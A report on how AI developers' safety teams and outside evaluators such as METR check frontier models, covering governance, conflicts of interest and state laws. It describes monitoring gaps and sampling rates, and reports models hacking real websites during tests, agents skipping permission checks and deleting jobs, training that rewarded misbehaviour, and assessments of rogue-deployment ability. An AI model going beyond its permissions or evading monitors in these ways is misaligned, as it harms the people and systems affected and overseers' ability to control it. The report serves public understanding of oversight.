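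Less capable models offer one source of independence. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of small, freely downloadable models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the small models made many more mistakes than the leading ones, and a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, although it was equivalent to just 1.4 independent judges.

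## Safety teams inside AI developers

The first people to check a new AI model usually work for the developer that trained it. They can test the model during training, before any outsider sees it, but they work for the same company as the people who want to release it, and most are paid partly in its shares. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety teams that do this work. The teams differ mainly in who above them can stop a release that the chief executive wants.

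### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. The executives who made the promise also controlled the computers, so it gave the team little protection.

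News reports that month also revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

OpenAI then relied more on its board, which created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. Altman left in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. Below the committee, under rules OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a group of senior employees reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides.

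In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

- The committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
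- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see its information.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes to this arrangement.

These conditions make the committee much harder to abolish than a team. OpenAI has closed at least two more safety-related teams since Superalignment, one in October 2024 and another in February 2026, without needing anyone's permission. But the committee's other members also sat on the company's board when the agreement took effect, and the foundation owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power to halt a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

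Google DeepMind has no comparable committee. In 2025 two internal councils reviewed its work, one co-chaired by its chief operating officer and the other led by Shane Legg, a co-founder. Its safety rules from that year require a review of the safety case before it releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure with more independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Its safety researchers receive Alphabet shares, though the value of those shares depends less on any single model than the value of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic does.

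### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, has the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. In 2023, Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The Trust has little part in ordinary decisions about models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, leaves most of these to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report, its argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. The July 2026 version of the policy sets out these steps:

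1. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.
4. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

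The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. Otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards. The board could still replace the chief executive, but that is a drastic way to settle a dispute about one model.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of possible breaches. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a large stake in the company, took the post in 2024. In the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, the person in charge of the requirements is not responsible for cost or schedule.

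Anthropic has added some protections against misuse of these powers. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one board member can receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

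Control over the requirements matters because they have changed. Anthropic's policy once set a threshold at AI that could "significantly help" attackers develop new biological or chemical weapons, but since May 2026 the threshold has been AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August the company judged that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, and the board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose those changes and then judge the models against them.

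The policy has also become less strict about when Anthropic must pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a promise to delay in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This may be true, but the change leaves the safety team with no fixed rule to invoke when a competitor is close behind.

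Another weakness of internal reviewers may be their financial interest in the company. Under Anthropic's standard for outside review of its risk reports, the reviewing organization, the individuals who do the work and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Employees who hold its shares could not meet this standard. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had filed for a public offering by late October 2026, so their shares may also soon be easier to sell.

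### Releases that changed

The best argument for internal teams is that they can influence a model while it is still easy to change. Anthropic trained the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly on examples in which a model misbehaved and then reported it. The examples were meant to teach the reporting, but a bug caused the training to reward the misbehaviour too. At that stage the model was about twice as likely as a comparable earlier one to continue harmful text that someone had started on its behalf. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, and Anthropic then restarted training from before the faulty data (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). An outside evaluator testing the finished model might have noticed something odd, but would have struggled to trace it to one dataset and could not have restarted the training.

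Employees also know where the safeguards are weak. In early 2026 a staff member of METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff use its models. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, but Anthropic already knew of worse ones. Its staff knew the system's weaknesses well, but serious ones remained after they had found them.

The clearest delay came after pre-release tests showed that Anthropic's Mythos models were far better at hacking than earlier ones. The company gave them only to selected organizations, partly to help secure important software, and delayed general release until it had stronger safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, is the same trained model as Mythos 5 with more filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings. Amodei later listed the delay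 among the safety measures that had cost the company most.

OpenAI has delayed releases too. In July 2025 it postponed a publicly downloadable model, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it in August. A year later it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

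In each of these cases management agreed to the delay. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so its leaders used their own judgement. These decisions show that safety tests can change a release when leaders take them seriously, but they don't show whether a safety team could stop a chief executive who disagreed. Rickover's record similarly doesn't show who could have stopped him. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, isn't evidence either way, because the company told Axios that it was one of many experimental versions it had never intended to release.

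Employees were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. Internal use can be dangerous because a model may help train its successors or have access to sensitive systems. Anthropic therefore reviews such models before wide internal use, and it first tried Model 2 in areas with better controls. But these reviews are much shorter than the ones before a public release, consist mostly of discussions among the people involved, and rely largely on tests of earlier versions. An outside body that examined models only just before their public release would be too late to address this risk.

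Some companies might prefer to have no separate safety team. Mowshowitz reports that Elon Musk said his company xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Naval Reactors works on the same principle, but it also trains its engineers for years and has a director whom the Navy cannot remove on its own.

### Colleagues as reviewers

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team is closer to a separate checker. In October 2025 the company published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against people's intentions in ways that could lead to catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the Stress-Testing Team wrote a review of it, and METR wrote another.

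Both teams saw evidence not included in the report, as well as the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic asked them to comment on whether those removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Both accepted the overall estimate but questioned some of the evidence and arguments. After several rounds of comments, Anthropic substantially revised its account of how sabotage might happen. It didn't accept every criticism, but it published the reviews.

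The reviewers read the work, disputed parts of it and put their names to the result, which is far more than QinetiQ did for the Nimrod. But Ziegler and Hubinger worked for the company whose models they were assessing, and they may have shared its assumptions about which dangers were likely. Their agreement with METR is some evidence against favouritism, but it would be stronger if each team had gathered its own evidence.

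The exercise also contributed to changes in Anthropic's training methods that were meant to keep its models' written reasoning honest and easy to monitor. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and this text can reveal bad intentions. If the system that rewards a model during training has access to the text, the model may learn to write whatever earns a reward instead of describing what it is doing.

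Anthropic later found that it had mistakenly exposed the reasoning of several models to the reward system during training. The error affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had believed that it had already removed almost all the causes, but then it found more. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such failures would be far more dangerous with more powerful systems, but credits the company for disclosing them. The reviewers had helped to change Anthropic's plans, but somebody also had to check that the training software followed them.

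### A review by Claude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included a new kind of internal review. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5, one of its Claude models, access to internal messages, documents and code. It then asked the model whether the draft chapter on misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

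Claude's review called the chapter candid and largely faithful to the record, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a method for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into the training data, where a model could learn the answers. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident that was especially informative about its models' behavior, when it could have omitted only the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

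Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which models attacked real targets during hacking tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Claude's review also revealed that senior people had argued on both sides, which readers could not have learned from the final rating alone.

A model can compare a long draft with thousands of internal messages much faster than a person. People can then look up the messages it cites, so they don't have to trust its judgement. This makes it useful for finding omissions, including embarrassing ones an employee might hesitate to raise.

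The review is much less useful for deciding whether Claude itself is safe. Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment. If its training had given it a hidden reason to conceal its own faults, the review would have been least reliable when Anthropic most needed it. Even without deception, a model trained by Anthropic may have learned Anthropic's view of which problems are serious. Anthropic also chose the questions and the material. Using another developer's model would remove some of these shared weaknesses, but leading models make many of the same mistakes. Anthropic would also have to let a competitor's product read its internal records.

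Claude already does much of Anthropic's routine checking. Two older Claude models read samples of what the company's AI agents do, and staff examine about 50 suspicious cases a week. The samples include all the output of some common types of agent, 0.2% of certain other traffic in which models use tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the hacking incidents behind the higher risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

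### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed a failure in a simpler safeguard. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters called classifiers to block conversations that might help someone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where outside vendors' workers talk to models and judge their answers to help train them. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

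The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of conversations that the filters would have flagged, so nobody monitoring the flags could have told a platform with no filters from one with no dangerous conversations. This latent condition dated from the month Anthropic introduced the filters.

The Next Web reports that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Most of the vendors' workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate fixed answers. By Anthropic's account, before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor and used the models without the filters.

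Anthropic missed the gap in its earlier risk report, in February 2026, because it did not treat the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. Other reviewers at the time were examining different subjects. The Stress-Testing Team had access to the redacted parts of a report on sabotage, and METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research. An outsider reviewing the section on biological weapons might also have missed the gap if Anthropic had supplied the list of places to check.

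The Next Web's account does not identify who found the missing filters. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outsider told Anthropic about another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was running without the biological filters. Anyone investigating this would have had reason to check which filters were on, so the tip may have led Anthropic to the larger gap. This is a guess based on the timing, but if it is right, an internal check found the gap only after an outsider's report prompted Anthropic to look there.

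Once it knew, Anthropic used its access to all the conversations to search for misuse. It had another Claude model, Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period.

| Conversations flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From contractors deliberately testing the safeguards | 378 |
| From everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and 30 chosen at random from the contractors' tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have been put to harmless or harmful use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short. Mowshowitz is less reassured by this argument, because an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one answer.

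Reading the flagged conversations shows how many were false alarms, but not how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate that by checking what share of the contractors' deliberately harmful test conversations the model had flagged. Anthropic's teams and its contractors had sent more than 1,100 conversations that looked dangerous enough to flag, and no filter had stopped any of them. The people involved may have assumed that the filters were meant to be off for their work, much as Eastern's mechanics assumed that somebody else had fitted the oil seals.

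In February, Anthropic raised its assessment of the biological risk from very low to low, and said it was now more likely to have undiscovered problems similar to those it had already found. In one case, filters meant to keep a set of harmful examples out of its training data had been set up wrongly for several generations of models before anyone noticed. In another, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor started agents that could skip permission checks, and the company found out only when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs.

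Mowshowitz gives another example. One test gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents the models hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when similar events at OpenAI prompted it to search its own records.

The biological filters were off for all of this traffic, so a single test message that they should have blocked would have revealed the problem on the first day. By comparison, the Navy would have had only about an even chance of catching the falsified steel tests with one random sample a year. Knowing that the feedback platforms needed testing would have been harder, since the safety staff had left them off their list. The team that pays for computing could have supplied a better list, because 133 million exchanges would have shown up in its bills.

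## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk claims

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and takes no payment from the companies that develop them. In 2026 it published several reviews of the risks from these models, on varying terms. No company could block its May report. Anthropic could have blocked its October review, but didn't. METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal data for its November assessments, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

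### Four companies in one report

Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used for their own work. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored such models. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have kept it running against serious efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

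Earlier contracts required METR to submit some of its reports for approval, but the new ones did not. Each company could still remove non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so this option could make the industry look safer than it was.

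METR said it had offered these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. That dependence also affected which removals it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly supported nor important to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones.

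### A review that Anthropic could have vetoed

In October METR reviewed the chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept all its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but nobody outside would know about a review it had vetoed, so one published review is weak evidence of how it would treat a more damaging one.

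Anthropic had rated the risk as low, and METR's best guess was the same, but for different reasons. Anthropic based its rating on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. METR relied mainly on the models' limited abilities. It thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Each new model is likely to be more capable, so if the risk is low only because current models are too weak to do much damage, the rating could become wrong with the next release.

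The internal version also contained examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to METR than the public version had suggested. METR could find such differences by reading Anthropic's document, but not problems that Anthropic had overlooked, such as the missing filters on its feedback platforms before the company discovered them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access for the work it published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

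METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. The main public evidence was an index combining many tests, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

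In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

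The two organizations' central estimates were not far apart. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it raised that pace to about 1.8 times that of the earlier period, when AI was already giving some help. The organizations disagreed mainly about how much uncertainty to show the public, and METR could raise the issue only because it had read the private report.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although some removals were hard to describe without revealing what was removed. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other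 developers. Speeding them up is a safety concern if rapid progress is dangerous, but the information is also commercially valuable, and readers cannot tell which consideration decided a particular case.

| | May: four companies | October: Anthropic | November: Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could examine | Internal models and non-public information | The internal risk report | Extensive internal data, the internal risk report and staff |
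| The company's power over the text | Remove its non-public information, or withdraw without notice | Veto the review or remove any part | Remove any non-public information |
| What the company removed | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that the removed evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer removals but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. The removals were a serious loss because METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Second opinions are most useful for such evidence, but only Anthropic and METR could assess it.

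In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argued that developers' safety claims were still too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should investigate like scientists and publish as much evidence as possible. This would let other developers copy safety methods that worked and let scientists outside the industry join the debate. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Six weeks later, METR's own assessment could only partly meet this standard.

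### Tests from one supplier

An outside organization can also introduce a shared weakness. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its models gained access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Running more models through these tests did not protect against such an error, because every run relied on the same isolation.

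Anthropic first used AI agents to search its test records. The search found three of the incidents but missed a set of records in which models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed that set in August while assembling files to share with METR, and found the fourth incident there, dating from January. METR contributed to this discovery indirectly, because Anthropic had to hand over its files.

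Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The company also knew about the four when it designed the search, and it used one of its models to look for misconduct by its other models.

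### Money, jobs and personal ties

Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment, which METR used mostly to analyse data. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of judging evaluators' independence that counts such credits as only partial control of resources, because the provider can withdraw them, but treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts. METR's more serious dependence is on information, because money from donors could probably replace free model use but not access to Anthropic's internal data. QinetiQ also had a reason to keep the Ministry of Defence happy, but that reason was revenue rather than information.

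Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, using METR's own disclosures, that one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. Another METR staff member had recently left OpenAI before working on the May report, which covered OpenAI. The first case is more serious, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company has a direct reason not to offend it. A former employee may know where the company's weaknesses are and feel free to describe them, especially after selling any shares.

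Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to developers' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to stop reviewing Anthropic if it followed the rules for financial auditors, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

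A broader criticism concerns effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped links between AI companies, charities and twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Some wealthy people both invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asked how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the people who evaluated those companies. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy has a similar test of whether an outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

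AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at AI developers are well suited to evaluating those companies' models. This explains the ties but doesn't remove their effects. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes without knowing one another, and evaluators who learned about AI risk from the same people could easily overlook the same dangers.

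This shared outlook does not necessarily favour the companies. People in this movement tend to worry more than most about AI catastrophes, so they may be harder on developers on that subject than other evaluators would be, but pay less attention to other harms, such as a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly. The November assessment is some evidence that METR does not simply confirm what it already believes, since by Mowshowitz's account its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But the finding was not especially unwelcome to Anthropic, whose chief executive had been warning about accelerating AI research since September.

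### What companies did with the findings

An evaluation improves safety only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how often that happened. The researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. From these, they selected 211 unfavourable findings that concerned identifiable models or developers and could count as safety hazards under the developers' own rules, then looked for public responses.

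| What the researchers counted | Findings |
|---|---|
| Unfavourable findings they could trace | 211 |
| Those that led to a documented response in public policy | 40 |
| Those that led to binding action | 1 |
| Findings that met their criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%, had a response that met the researchers' strict standard. A company had to announce a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credit the evaluation. A company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or had already been working on it, would count as not responding. The share of problems that developers fixed could therefore be much higher than 14%.

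The public still has no good way to find out how AI developers respond to evaluators' findings. Unlike the US secretary of transportation, who must respond publicly to the National Transportation Safety Board, developers mostly have no duty to answer evaluators in public. Requiring them to respond publicly to each serious finding would show which findings went unanswered, and it would cost much less than another round of tests.

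### Rules for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Evaluators need adequate access to the model, computing power and time, and must control their methods and how they present their results. The developer may not control the evaluator's organization or finances. METR used the standard's checklist for its May report.

The checklist covers whether any evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not recent jobs or pending offers. The METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic therefore counted as having no simultaneous employment, and readers learned of the talks from a separate disclosure. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests in the previous four years.

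A financial tie to a competitor can be a problem too. In November 2026 OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic still holds the shares or has any control over the company. Even if Anthropic has control, AEF-1 would only require Goodfire to disclose the stake. American heart-disease specialists have a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug company can join the discussion but cannot vote on recommendations related to those ties.

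In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing more from financial auditing. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and working for a developer. Standard contracts would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke accreditation. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit relied on the company's own claims. The first level describes the best current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

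In a field this small, waiting periods exclude some of the few people who understand the systems. A shorter restriction could address the worst conflict of interest by barring evaluators from discussing jobs with a company while they are assessing it.

Evaluators have written much of this guidance themselves. AEF-1's first author, who works for the evaluator Transluce, also co-wrote the auditing proposal, as did three METR employees. This is natural in a young field, but it may help explain why the checklist is so lenient about staff who move between developers and evaluators.

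### Choosing and paying evaluators

Developers still choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic listed SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR, and said evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), nevertheless cite Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture as an example of developers commissioning and paying for evaluations. They compare this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first did not give them the top rating.

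The proposed alternative is a clearinghouse, with a common fund that developers would be legally required to pay into. An independent administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each assessment. Part of the fund would pay for repeat assessments, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto. Evaluators could not sell advice to the developers they assess. If a developer withheld information, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so that withholding it would not lead to a favorable assessment.

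This closely resembles the new rules in the Gujarat trial, which greatly reduced false reports. But Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same standard measurements. An administrator choosing a group to assess an AI developer's training methods might find only two or three that are qualified, and the company might know all of them. The fund could train new groups, as Kalkar and colleagues also propose. Until then, the guaranteed income may matter more than the choice of evaluator, because it would let an evaluator publish an unwelcome report without losing its funding.

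### Licences and legal duties

Several American states have begun to give evaluators a legal role. Many of their laws concern "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that a state or the federal government would approve to check AI systems.

| Law or proposal | Status | Effect on developers and evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | The state can approve evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers need not use them |
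| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved evaluators, whose findings can support a company's case in a civil lawsuit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law July 2026 | Large developers need a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Large developers would need an assessment every six months by a federally licensed evaluator |

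The Illinois law goes furthest of those already passed, because it requires audits by auditors who are financially independent of the developers. A licence alone, as in California, can show that an evaluator is competent, but it doesn't give the evaluator access to anything.

A related rule in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The rule covers tests of models, so a company could probably meet it without showing outsiders how it monitors the agents its own staff use, which was the subject of METR's May report.

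Laws also determine what happens after an alarming result. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under that rule, the doubts METR raised in October about Anthropic's methods would have had no legal consequence, because METR still thought the risk was low.

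### Access and distance

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR can look at Anthropic's records only as long as the company allows it.

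Access helps outside evaluators even when they have no legal authority. After a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system, METR noted that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to see whatever a company's own risk assessors see, and to be given a reason whenever the company refuses a request. Under their proposal, evaluators would work at the company continuously, publish at least every three months, and take serious concerns to the board or a similar body. The company would have to publish its plans for acting on the evaluators' recommendations.

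Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may make friends there, look for jobs there and adopt its assumptions. Rotating them would limit this, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for several evaluators at each company, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

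The letter would let companies remove information to protect intellectual property, security and a few other interests, but only for a limited time. Anthropic could probably have justified many of its November removals under this rule, but it would have had to release the evidence eventually. Technical details quickly lose their value to competitors when progress is this fast, so a one-year delay might protect most of what Anthropic wanted to protect while still letting outside scientists check METR's reasoning.

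Another option is to split the work between two evaluators. One would work inside the company and gather evidence. The other, with a different background and no continuing relationship with the company, would read all of that evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish its own conclusion. The second evaluator could catch mistakes in the first one's reasoning, but would miss anything absent from the evidence it was given. To catch such omissions, it would need to choose some of the company's records at random and ask for the originals.

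## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

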